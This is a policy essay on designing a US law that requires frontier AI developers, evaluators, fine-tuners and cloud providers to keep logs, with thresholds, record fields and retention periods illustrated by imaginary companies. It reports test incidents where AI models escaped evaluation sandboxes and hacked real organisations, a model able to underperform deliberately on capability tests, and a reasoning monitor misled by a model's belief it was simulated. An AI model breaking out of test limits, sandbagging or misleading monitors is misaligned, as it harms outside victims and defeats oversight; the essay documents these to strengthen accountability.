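Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford to comply, and many companies already have it audited, but it isn't directly connected to what a model can do. A laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. Under the state laws, it would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the models it released, but it wouldn't have to produce a framework or quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The state test also responds slowly. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028, whereas the FRONTIER Act recalculates on the first day of every month.

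Revenue from AI alone is harder to check, and revenue from a single system, which the Kill Switch Act would use, is harder still. If a subscription gives customers access to five models at one price, the company has to decide how much of the fee to assign to each model. The Act would cover only systems that an operator makes available to third parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Rep. Lieu's office says the current text would also not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

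The revenue figures are fairly arbitrary. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes an earlier Anthropic proposal that put the revenue threshold at around $100 million, a fifth of the figure in Anthropic's June framework. Anthropic would be subject to either rule.

Spending on AI is a better guide than revenue to how much AI development a company does, since a laboratory with no sales still has to pay for chips and researchers. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. Auditors can verify the payments, but they need to judge how much of a shared cost to include, such as the cost of a data centre that serves customers by day and trains models at night. The Act's $1 billion threshold covers 36 months, or about $333 million a year on average, which is a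 third of Anthropic's figure.

But the Act also requires more than $50 million in revenue over the same period for a developer to fall in the large tier. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would therefore stay out of that tier, even though a spending test ought to catch it. Congress could fix this by removing the revenue condition.

The number of operations needed to reach the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold would depend on the price of computing. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Then $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^25 operations, and Alder's pretraining alone would exceed the threshold. If the price fell to $1 an hour, $100 million would buy 1.44 × 10^26 operations, and Alder's finished model would no longer qualify.

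Whether a law requires a model to meet both of its tests or only one can matter as much as the figures. New York's original bill required both 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, so a model could have fallen out of scope as computing got cheaper. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would cover a model that met either test, so one that passed 10^26 operations would stay covered even if prices fell.

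### Measured capability

Governments have begun to use capability tests, so far mostly on a voluntary basis. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to take part in benchmarking their models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The order also asked them to give the government access to covered frontier models up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). Anthropic's framework suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as training a dangerous model comes to require less computing. The Kill Switch Act would direct the Secretary to consider capabilities when revising its definitions.

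Using capability as the only test for coverage creates a serious timing problem. Alder cannot know at the start of training how its model will score, so it might go several months without keeping logs before learning that they were required.

The scores are also hard to verify. They depend on the tools the model has, how long it may work and whether the testers have switched off its safeguards. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could test its model halfheartedly. The model might also deliberately underperform, which OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra could do. A regulator could run its own tests, but it would first have to decide which models to test, probably based on compute.

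Capability works better as a second way to bring a model under the law. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. A US statute could let a regulator do the same based on published test evidence, with a right of appeal, while keeping compute and money as the ordinary tests.

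### How many models each line would catch

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. Their 90% intervals were 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. The forecast's accuracy so far is hard to judge without compute figures for recent closed models.

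These figures count models, and one company may train many. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* predicts that Anthropic's tests would capture only a small number of companies, although its compute threshold is ten times lower than the states'. The financial tests keep that number small. A lower compute threshold would therefore add little burden for small companies if a financial test accompanied it, though large companies would have to keep records on more models.

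Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier. Their median forecast was that 14 to 16 new models a year would be covered through 2028 if a law applied to any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. That would give a regulator a steadier workload, but a developer would need its competitors' compute totals to work out whether it was covered. SB 53 directs the officials who review California's definitions to prefer tests that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, and a moving threshold does badly on both criteria. A regulator with confidential totals could publish the resulting threshold once a year, which would help developers apply it before training but would not help outsiders verify it.

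### When efficient models fall below the line

As training becomes more efficient, models with a given level of ability can fall below a fixed compute threshold. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, abilities that took 10^26 operations in January 2027 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 by January 2029. The estimate is very uncertain, and their range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time implies that the computing needed would fall by a factor of about 3 to 28 over those two years.

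How much this matters depends on the purpose of the law. If officials want early evidence of new dangers, a high threshold may work well for some time, because new abilities are most likely to appear first in the largest models, and officials could learn from those models' records before smaller ones caught up. If the aim is to cover every model that could do serious harm, a fixed threshold will fail. California's legislature acknowledged this gap, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation.

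Combining tests closes some of the gaps now, as three more imaginary developers illustrate. Birch has a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It has no sales and spent $1.5 billion on AI in its first year. Cedar is a retailer with $30 billion in annual revenue that has trained a model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It spends $250 million a year on AI and earns almost nothing from it. Hazel spends $700 million a year on AI and earns $900 million from a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train.

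| Developer | State laws | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Not covered | Covered |
| Cedar | Heavier duties | Lighter duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hazel | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered at $2 a chip-hour | Covered |

The EU would cover all three once they placed their models on its market. A US statute could impose its full duties on all three if it applied to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and have either $500 million in total annual revenue or $1 billion in annual AI spending. More companies like Cedar, for which AI is a sideline, would then have to keep detailed records. The statute would still not cover a small, efficient developer with little money. Designation based on test evidence could cover that developer, but probably only after it had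 trained the model.

### Who may move the figures

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It can recommend broadening or narrowing them, but only the legislature can change them. New York's yearly reports from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029 may also recommend updates. Elected politicians therefore keep the decision, and they may take a year or more to act on a recommendation.

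The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, with a review at least every two years. An increase could take effect 180 days after publication, much faster than most legislation. Rep. Trahan's office describes the increases in its summary as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk".

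That purpose conflicts with the one-way power. The bill requires the Under Secretary to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Suppose the review found that developers could now build dangerous models with 2 × 10^25 operations. The Under Secretary could publish that finding but could not extend the law to those models. Under the July text, which would also have stopped states from adding new obligations, only Congress could have closed the gap nationally.

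The restriction has some merit because it prevents an agency from extending its own reach to ever smaller companies, and a developer below the threshold knows that it will stay there unless Congress acts. The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and annually after that. A developer planning an 18-month project couldn't be sure which definitions would apply when it ended.

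Congress could instead let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold within limits. For example, it might set a floor of 10^25 operations and require published reasons and a year's notice for any reduction. Going below the floor would need a new law. Yearly reviews, which Anthropic's framework also recommends, would suit the present pace of change better than reviews every two years.

### Regulating the model or the company

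Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan think lawmakers have focused too much on models. Their Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), proposes applying frontier duties to the largest developers as organisations, with a trigger such as total spending on AI research and development. They argue that training compute is a fragile proxy because developers keep changing how they build models. Much of the risk also depends on the company's conduct, including how it protects weights and uses its models internally. Financial regulators already supervise banks as institutions as well as checking their individual products.

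The July attack on Hugging Face supports part of this argument. The attacking agents ran on more than one model, and many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for the software service they used. If a law had required logs only for models above a compute threshold, OpenAI would have had to separate those models' activity from everything else on the service, which it could not do from the credential alone.

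A law that covers only large companies would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model. A spending threshold could also cover a company that spends $1 billion on software for recommending films but builds nothing close to a frontier model. And some duties make sense only for a particular model. For example, a regulator needs to know which version a developer tested and who approved it, however much the company spends.

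The state laws already combine the two approaches, since they cover a company because of its model and use its revenue to determine how extensive its duties are. But the company's framework and its reports on internal use have to cover only its frontier models. If Alder ran agents on a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, these duties would not apply to those agents, even if they had the same access to Alder's servers as agents on a larger model.

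A logging law could require some records for the whole company and others for individual models. A company that met a combined test would log what all its agents did on its shared systems, whichever models they used. It would also keep compute ledgers, evaluation results and approval records for each model above the compute line. Alder would have to log its agent's 02:14 connection to an outside server even if the agent was running on one of its smaller models.

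## Decide which organisations must keep and submit records

A law that covers Alder may still miss much of the evidence about Alder's model, because other organisations hold that evidence. Suppose Alder trains the model on rented chips, and a sister company runs the group's computer network. An outside firm tests how well the model can attack software. After release, a software company fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of data) and sells it to a hospital.

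| Stage | Who holds records | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Alder | Compute ledger, training logs, saved checkpoints |
| Training | The cloud provider that rents out the chips | Type and number of chips, hours of use, bills |
| Internal use | The affiliate that runs the network | Connections to outside addresses, account permissions |
| Testing | The outside evaluator | Test settings, network logs, sometimes transcripts |
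| Modification | The software company | Computing used, changes to safeguards, its own test results |
| Use | The hospital, as deployer | Staff requests, actions on hospital systems, complaints |

The US frontier laws place almost all their duties on the developer. This lets the regulator hold one organisation responsible for all the records, but Alder cannot submit a log that a contractor never made. A workable rule would make the developer responsible for assembling the records and require the other organisations in the table to keep a small set of original records.

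### Affiliates, foreign developers and universities

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act add a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, so a group cannot escape the heavier duties by moving its model into a small subsidiary. New York's definition covers control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", according to a summary by IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management. The US House of Representatives text mentions only control through an intermediary so, read literally, it would not count a parent company that owns its laboratory directly. A court might overlook the omission, but Congress could avoid the question by copying New York's wording.

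Counting the combined revenue of a corporate group doesn't require each company in the group to keep records. If Alder's sister company deletes network logs after thirty days, Alder can truthfully say that it never had them. A logging law should therefore extend the developer's duty to records held by its affiliates. This is reasonable because the companies share an owner who can order them to comply.

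Legislators can easily write a law that covers foreign developers. New York's Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a summary of the Illinois Act by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that all three state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. Obtaining logs from a company with no American office or assets is much harder. New York requires large developers to name three contacts, who can receive a request for logs but may have none to provide.

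The EU AI Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who must keep a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. A US law could require the same of foreign developers that sell access to American customers. It would be harder to enforce against a developer that only posts its weights online.

Exemptions for universities have limited practical importance, because a university would have to spend about $140 million, at $2 a chip-hour, to pass the compute threshold in the state laws. New York's original bill excluded accredited universities from its large-developer duties while they did academic research. IRMI's summary of the amended Act mentions no such exemption, though a summary could leave one out. The Act's definition of a person includes any "nongovernmental organization", which appears to cover private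 universities but perhaps not state ones. The EU exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Purpose is a better basis for an exemption than type of institution. But an agent in a university laboratory can also reach the internet, so a research exemption from publishing reports should not extend to keeping logs.

### Breaches at an outside evaluator

The strongest case for covering contractors comes from tests run by Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, according to ComplexDiscovery. Irregular built simulated company networks and asked models to break in and retrieve hidden information, an exercise called capture the flag. Some test machines had internet access they should not have had, and models from several developers attacked real organisations.

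Anthropic went looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reading old transcripts on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest was from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's files for about three months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open internet connection, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

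The disclosure on 30 July was incomplete. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth breach, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The AI agents Anthropic had used to search the transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August, about seven months after the breach, while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports no further cases of similar severity.

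A second reading also changed Anthropic's account of the incidents. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. If Anthropic had kept only its July summary, nobody could have corrected that account.

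Google's case took longer to become public. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May, one by guessing passwords and the others with credentials it found in a public repository. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. If Google first learned of the breaches then, discovery took at least two months. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini did stop once it identified the companies as real, but the barrier between the test and the internet had already failed.

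Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an outside organisation during a test by Irregular. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter on the breach questions how Meta detects unusual activity and how it authorises weaker safeguards during tests. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, was surprised that the developers had not been watching in real time.

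Irregular was the only organisation that worked with all of these developers. Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it reviewed the relevant logs after working with one of its customers on the problem. That customer was almost certainly Anthropic, which had contacted Irregular on 27 July. The breaches at Google and Meta might have stayed hidden longer if Anthropic had not reread its own transcripts.

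### What Irregular's logs could have shown

Irregular gives a fair explanation of why its monitoring missed the attacks. The models were supposed to carry out attacks, so ordinary security software flagged their permitted actions along with the unpermitted ones. The real intrusions occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular also had to finish most evaluations within 48 to 72 hours.

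A simpler check, for connections to public addresses, would have avoided much of this difficulty. If a test is supposed to have no internet access, any such connection is a warning, whatever the model is doing. Reading chains of thought would have been less reliable. Anthropic tried out a new monitor that does this, and it missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

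Some tests need internet access. Irregular argues that attack scenarios lose realism without it. ComplexDiscovery reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately enabled it in a test that led to 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. In tests that need access, the evaluator can check each connection against a list of permitted addresses.

Someone has to write down beforehand whether the models may use the internet. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, and Anthropic attributes the mismatch with the actual setup to a misunderstanding with Irregular. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so their expectations could differ. Irregular says it gave the models the internal addresses where they should find the target, while Anthropic says none of the prompts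 stated which systems were in scope. Both may be right, because telling a model where the target is does not forbid it to look elsewhere.

A law should require both companies to sign a test specification before the first run. This document, perhaps two pages long, would state which networks the model may reach, which systems it may attack, which safeguards are off and who is monitoring the test. In these cases, writing the specification could have revealed the disagreement, and checking the machines against it could have revealed the open connection.

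### Extending duties to contractors

Current US texts leave a gap in the reporting of outside testing. Neither New York's Act nor the FRONTIER Act counts giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as deployment, so Alder could send an unreleased model to an evaluator without publishing a report on it. This is sensible because a duty to publish would discourage testing. But the federal bill's quarterly risk summaries cover only "internal use", and Alder could argue that a test on a contractor's machines is not internal. Drafters can close the gap by defining internal use to include work that contractors do for the developer.

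The incident deadline in the US House of Representatives bill starts when the developer learns of an incident, so an evaluator that notices a breach first has no deadline and need not tell anyone. The mandate should require evaluators to tell the developer promptly, and should treat the developer as knowing what its contractors know. The Illinois Act already protects contractors from retaliation when they report safety concerns, according to Crowell & Moring.

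The federal bill has a model for such a clause. If a licensed verifier subcontracts part of an assessment, the subcontractor must "stand in the place of" the verifier and meet every obligation that applies to that work, while the verifier remains fully responsible. Congress could apply the same rule to evaluators that a developer hires, but only for logging and incident reporting.

Evaluators may object that they are small firms and that storing transcripts makes them a target for thieves. Theft is a real risk. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its infrastructure in May, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. To limit the burden, the developer can keep the full transcripts while the evaluator keeps the test specification and its own network logs. Each then holds evidence that the other cannot secretly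 change. Irregular itself recommends that companies agree on a framework for sharing transcripts before anything goes wrong.

This arrangement would not work with every evaluator. For instance, a US statute is unlikely to bind the UK's AI Security Institute, so a developer that gives the institute access to a model should have to ask for a copy of the logs as a condition of the test.

### Companies that modify a model

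Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. Alder's model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, so the threshold for modifying it is about 3.7 × 10^25 operations. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is instead one third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

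Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than either figure. Training Alder's model on another billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations. The company would need to use more than 15,000 times that amount to become a provider of a modified Alder model.

California and New York set a higher bar, because the modifier's own computing must pass their threshold. A company that used 4 × 10^25 operations to modify Alder's model would become a provider in the EU but not a frontier developer in New York. The federal bill is less clear about whether the original developer's computing counts towards the modifier's total.

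A high threshold makes sense for duties such as writing a safety framework, because a low one would burden thousands of companies that fine-tune a model to use legal vocabulary or a house style. It makes less sense for record-keeping, because even a short fine-tuning run can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. An investigator would then need to know who changed the model, which version they started from and how they changed it.

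Who keeps that record can depend on where the change is made. If customers fine-tune through Alder's own service, Alder already processes the data and should keep the record. Under the federal bill, adding a fine-tuning feature can count as a substantial modification, which would also require Alder to do a new risk assessment. If a company downloads the weights and changes them itself, it should keep the record whenever it offers the modified model to others. A company that uses the modified model only for its own routine work could reasonably be exempt.

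### Open-weight developers

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run copies without its knowledge. The developer can log everything up to that point, including training, testing and the decision to release, but not what others do with the model afterwards. A law that penalised it for lacking those later records would amount to a ban on open release. Legislators may want such a ban for some models, but they should debate it openly instead of imposing it through a logging duty.

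The duties before releasing an open-weight model should be at least as heavy as for a closed model, because the developer cannot recall the weights if it discovers a problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing weights is an example of a substantial modification, which calls for a risk assessment and a published report. Because some users will try to train away the model's safeguards, the test records should show how it behaves after such an attempt.

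The developer should also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the released files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Investigators who later find a model on an attacker's server can check it against the fingerprint to learn whether it has been modified. The weight-access log loses most of its value once the weights are released, but the developer should keep the earlier entries in case someone stole the weights before then.

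After releasing a model, a developer could reasonably be required to log any service it hosts itself, provide an address for reports of misuse and keep the reports it receives. Companies that host the model for paying customers can log their own services. Someone who runs the model privately may leave no record with anyone else, however these duties are assigned.

### Cloud providers as a second source

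Alder writes its own compute ledger, so a regulator would like something to check it against. The cloud provider already meters Alder's use to bill for it. Suppose the bills show 50,000 chips running for 64 days, each capable of at most 10^15 operations a second. Together, the chips could have performed no more than about 2.8 × 10^26 operations. At a more realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, they would have performed about 1.1 × 10^26, which matches Alder's ledger. If the ledger showed only 6 × 10^25, that would imply the chips ran at about 22% of their maximum, and an auditor should ask why.

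The regulator can use the comparison to detect a large understatement but not to establish an exact total, because bills don't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also divide its work among several providers, so the regulator would have to add up their figures. And the provider is not always independent of the developer. Google trains models in its own data centres, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic.

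Cloud customers have good reasons to object. They rent computing expecting that the provider will not inspect their work, and even a count of chips can reveal the size and timing of a company's next model. Several cloud providers also compete with their customers in AI. The duty should therefore cover only metering records, with no access to data, code or weights, and the provider should release those records only to the regulator.

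Cost is a weaker objection if cloud providers must keep records only on very large customers. The Commerce Department proposed a broader scheme in January 2024, which would have required providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. A logging mandate could instead cover only customers that use at least 35 million chip-hours a year, or about 5 × 10^25 operations at the realistic rate. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer at that threshold would pay about $70 million a year. Providers already meter usage, so the extra expense would lie mainly in storing the records securely and identifying accounts that belong to the same group. The regulator could then check the figure that determines whether the law applies. It would be enough for providers to produce the records on request, without regular filings.

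### Records for three organisations

Rowan and Larch are two more imaginary companies. Rowan trains a model with 1.3 × 10^26 operations and publishes its weights. Larch fine-tunes that model for law firms, using 2.4 × 10^21 operations, and sells access to the result.

| Organisation | Keep | Submit or hand over | No duty to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a large laboratory | Compute ledger, evaluation results, approvals, agent transcripts, system logs (including its affiliates'), weight-access log, alert history, and test specifications and transcripts from outside evaluations | Compute totals, periodic reports and incident reports; the underlying logs on request | Records of what customers do on their own systems |
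| Rowan, an open-weight developer | The same internal records as Alder, plus fingerprints of the released files, tests of safeguards after fine-tuning, logs of any service it hosts and reports of misuse | Compute totals, a report at release, any periodic reports its size requires and incidents it learns of; the underlying logs on request | Records of use on other people's machines |
| Larch, which fine-tunes others' models | The version it started from, computing used, changes to safeguards, tests before and after, the approval to sell and logs of the service it hosts | Nothing on a schedule; warnings of serious incidents to Rowan and the regulator, and other records on request | Records of Rowan's original training |

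## Specify what is logged and for how long

Of the laws covering these organisations, only the EU AI Act requires operational logs, and it requires them for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, not for frontier models as such. A drafter can borrow a little from it but will have to write most of a frontier logging clause from scratch.

### What existing rules require

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must cover events that help identify risks and major modifications, and events that help monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the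 result.

Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Article 12 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Alder's overnight agent does no work of this kind, so none of the three articles would cover its 02:14 connection.

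For general-purpose models, the EU mostly requires documents. The transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), commits signatories to keeping every earlier version of a model's documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. The safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets the same period for detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards.

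Signatories must also keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessments. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a ten-year duty to keep detailed records of safety and risk management, but the Code sets no retention period for records of these decisions. It also lets signatories wait to compile them until the AI Office asks, so scattered old emails might satisfy the requirement. The Code separately calls for a registry of every place that holds unreleased weights, and for alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device. A company doing this would probably produce a weight-access log, but the Code doesn't specify its fields or how long to keep it.

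The American rules cover documents only. An earlier RAISE text from the New York State Senate required large developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol, with the date of every revision. Under the final Act, developers must keep whatever they redact from their publications for five years, according to both Davis Wright Tremaine and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState says New York's regulator may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", but that power is a doubtful basis for a rule about internal logs.

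The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly does not list failure to keep a document among the breaches that carry a civil penalty. METR's comparison of the California, New York, Illinois and EU rules, updated in July 2026, gives retention periods for audit reports and incident documentation but none for operational logs.

| Rule | What someone must keep | Minimum period | Operational logs? |
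|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Six months | Yes |
| Code of Practice, model documentation | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | Ten years after the model goes on the market | No |
| Code of Practice, serious incidents | Information gathered about the incident | Five years from the incident or the document, whichever is later | Only those gathered for the incident |
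| Earlier RAISE text | Unredacted safety protocol and its revision history | Deployment plus five years | No |
| Final RAISE Act | Information redacted from publications | Five years | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unredacted audit report | Deployment plus five years | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Information redacted from publications | Five years | No |

### How vague wording produces useless logs

Suppose a statute required Alder to "maintain appropriate logs of agent activity". To comply, three of its teams might each log the same connection as follows.

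| Log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent platform | Run 8841, 02:14, "uploaded results" |
| Network gateway | 10.4.7.22 to 203.0.113.40, 48 kilobytes, 10:14:10 |
| Login service | 312 logins by account "research-shared", 9 March |

An auditor would struggle to tell that these entries belong together. The agent platform uses California time, the gateway uses UTC, and the login service records only a daily total. Forty agents may have been running on the machine at 10.4.7.22, and all of them may use the shared account. Searching the platform's log for the outside address would find nothing, because the platform stored a summary of the action instead of the command.

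Alder could fix this by giving each run a unique number and having every system copy that number into its entries. *Record-Keeping*, the appliedAI Institute's guide to Article 12 for engineers, suggests something similar for building models, with unique identifiers for datasets and a unique run ID that lets engineers reconstruct how they produced a model. Software companies already trace requests across many services this way, and open standards such as OpenTelemetry support this. But Article 12 doesn't mention a shared identifier, so a provider could plausibly claim to comply with three logs like Alder's.

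A statute should require entries about the same action to share an identifier. It could also give developers 24 hours to list every run that used a given outside address, credential or model version. An inspector could test this with a few addresses without having to judge whether the logging system was "appropriate".

### Choose the events

The clause can begin with the events that require a record:

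> A developer shall automatically record each of these events when it occurs on the developer's systems, or on a contractor's systems during work for the developer:
>
> 1. an agent's run starts, stops or hands work to another agent;
> 2. an agent calls a tool, sends a message to another agent or opens a network connection;
> 3. a person or program creates, uses or changes a credential that an agent can reach;
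> 4. a person or program reads, copies or moves model weights;
> 5. a person or program changes, suspends or restores a safeguard;
> 6. a monitor raises an alert, or a person decides how to respond to one;
> 7. a logging system stops, fails or restarts.

Without the seventh event, an auditor cannot tell whether a night with no log entries had no activity or the logging system was down. The list omits the compute ledger and evaluation results, which engineers assemble over days or months. These records need their own short clause. Agents that customers run through Alder's public service raise harder privacy questions, so a drafter may want lighter rules for them.

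### Two example records

Under such a clause, Alder's record of the 02:14 connection might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and run | Record 57 of run 8841; run 8790 started this run |
| Time | Began 2027-03-09 10:14:07.318 UTC; ended 10:14:10.902 |
| Agent and account | Agent A-20417, using a credential issued for this run only |
| Model version | Alder-4, checkpoint 0312, with the fingerprint of its weights |
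| System instructions | Version 36, with the fingerprint of the stored text |
| Permissions | Read the code repository; use the internal software service; no outside connections |
| Safeguards in force | Network policy 118; action monitor 4.2 |
| Action | Command-line tool; the exact command, which sends a file to 203.0.113.40 |
| Result | Connection succeeded; 48,211 bytes sent, 1,902 received; fingerprint of the stored output |
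| Monitor verdict | Flagged at 10:14:12 with a score of 0.71, against an alert level of 0.60 |
| Human approval | Required for outside connections; no request made |
| Source of the record | Tool server and network gateway, neither of which the agent can change |

The permissions barred outside connections, but the connection succeeded. To find out why, an investigator could look up network policy 118, which leads to a second record.

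| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | C-1904: network policy 117 replaced by 118 |
| Time in force | From 2027-03-09 00:40:00 UTC; planned end 06:00:00; actual end 15:20:31 |
| Setting before | Block all outside connections |
| Setting after | Allow outside connections |
| Reason | Security evaluation E-212 needs a public test server |
| Scope requested | 40 runs |
| Scope applied, as counted by the gateway | 2,300 runs on cluster 7, including run 8841 |
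| Requested by | A named engineer |
| Approved by | A named security manager with authority over cluster 7, at 00:31:15 |
| What the approver saw | The request and the test specification, but not the list of affected runs |
| Check after the change | None |
| Restored by | A named on-call engineer, after opening the alert from run 8841 at 15:05:44 |

The investigator now knows that someone applied an exception meant for 40 runs to a whole cluster, and that it was still in force more than four hours after its planned end, when the agent used it. Nobody opened the agent's alert for nearly five hours. Under the vague statute, Alder might have recorded the policy change only as "updated network settings".

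The approval fields record people's names because a job title is weak evidence of oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says the Act's rules on human oversight call for more than an organisational chart. An organisation should be able to produce the reviewer's name, their authority, what triggers an intervention and the route for escalating a problem, none of which the chart proves.

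*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. The paper proposes a minimum set of records of those interactions. The argument is weaker for an agent working alone overnight, but it applies well to approvals. If a manager approves a 300-line command four seconds after opening it, a record containing only the word "approved" omits the most important fact, which is how briefly the manager had the command open. Recording what the approver saw, and the times of opening and deciding, would make the log only slightly larger, whereas recording everything the manager did that day would be surveillance of staff for little benefit.

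### Detail and clocks

The clause should require the exact command and its result, since a summary reflects someone's view of what mattered. But developers should be free to store repeated text only once. An agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step. If each of 200 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the run contains 200,000 tokens of distinct text, but a system that saves the full input every time would store about 20 million. Alder can save each piece once and refer to it in the records by its fingerprint. For passwords and access tokens, it should store a keyed fingerprint in place of the secret. Investigators can then find every use of a stolen credential, and anyone who steals the log won't get working credentials from it.

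Clock error needs a numerical limit. If the gateway's clock runs five seconds slow, the connection will appear to precede the command that caused it. The clause could require every system to log UTC times to the millisecond and keep its clock within 100 milliseconds of a common reference. Ordinary time-synchronisation software can usually achieve this inside a data centre. Each system should also log its measured clock error and number the events in each run, because timestamps may not show which of two nearly simultaneous actions came first. These rules would have spared METR's investigators from estimating when OpenAI's agents acted.

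### Set the retention periods

The incidents of 2026 suggest that the EU's six-month minimum is too short for frontier developers. Anthropic found its January breach about seven months later, by which time a company following that minimum could have deleted the transcripts. Annual audits also need logs to be kept longer, because an auditor who reviews 2027 in the spring of 2028 may want a record that is already fifteen months old, and may have more questions in the summer.

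| Record | Suggested period |
|---|---|
| Full text of agent runs, including chains of thought and tool results | Two years |
| Event records, such as the tool call above | Five years |
| Compute ledger, evaluation results, approvals, safeguard changes and weight-access log | Until five years after the developer last uses or offers the model, or any model trained from it |

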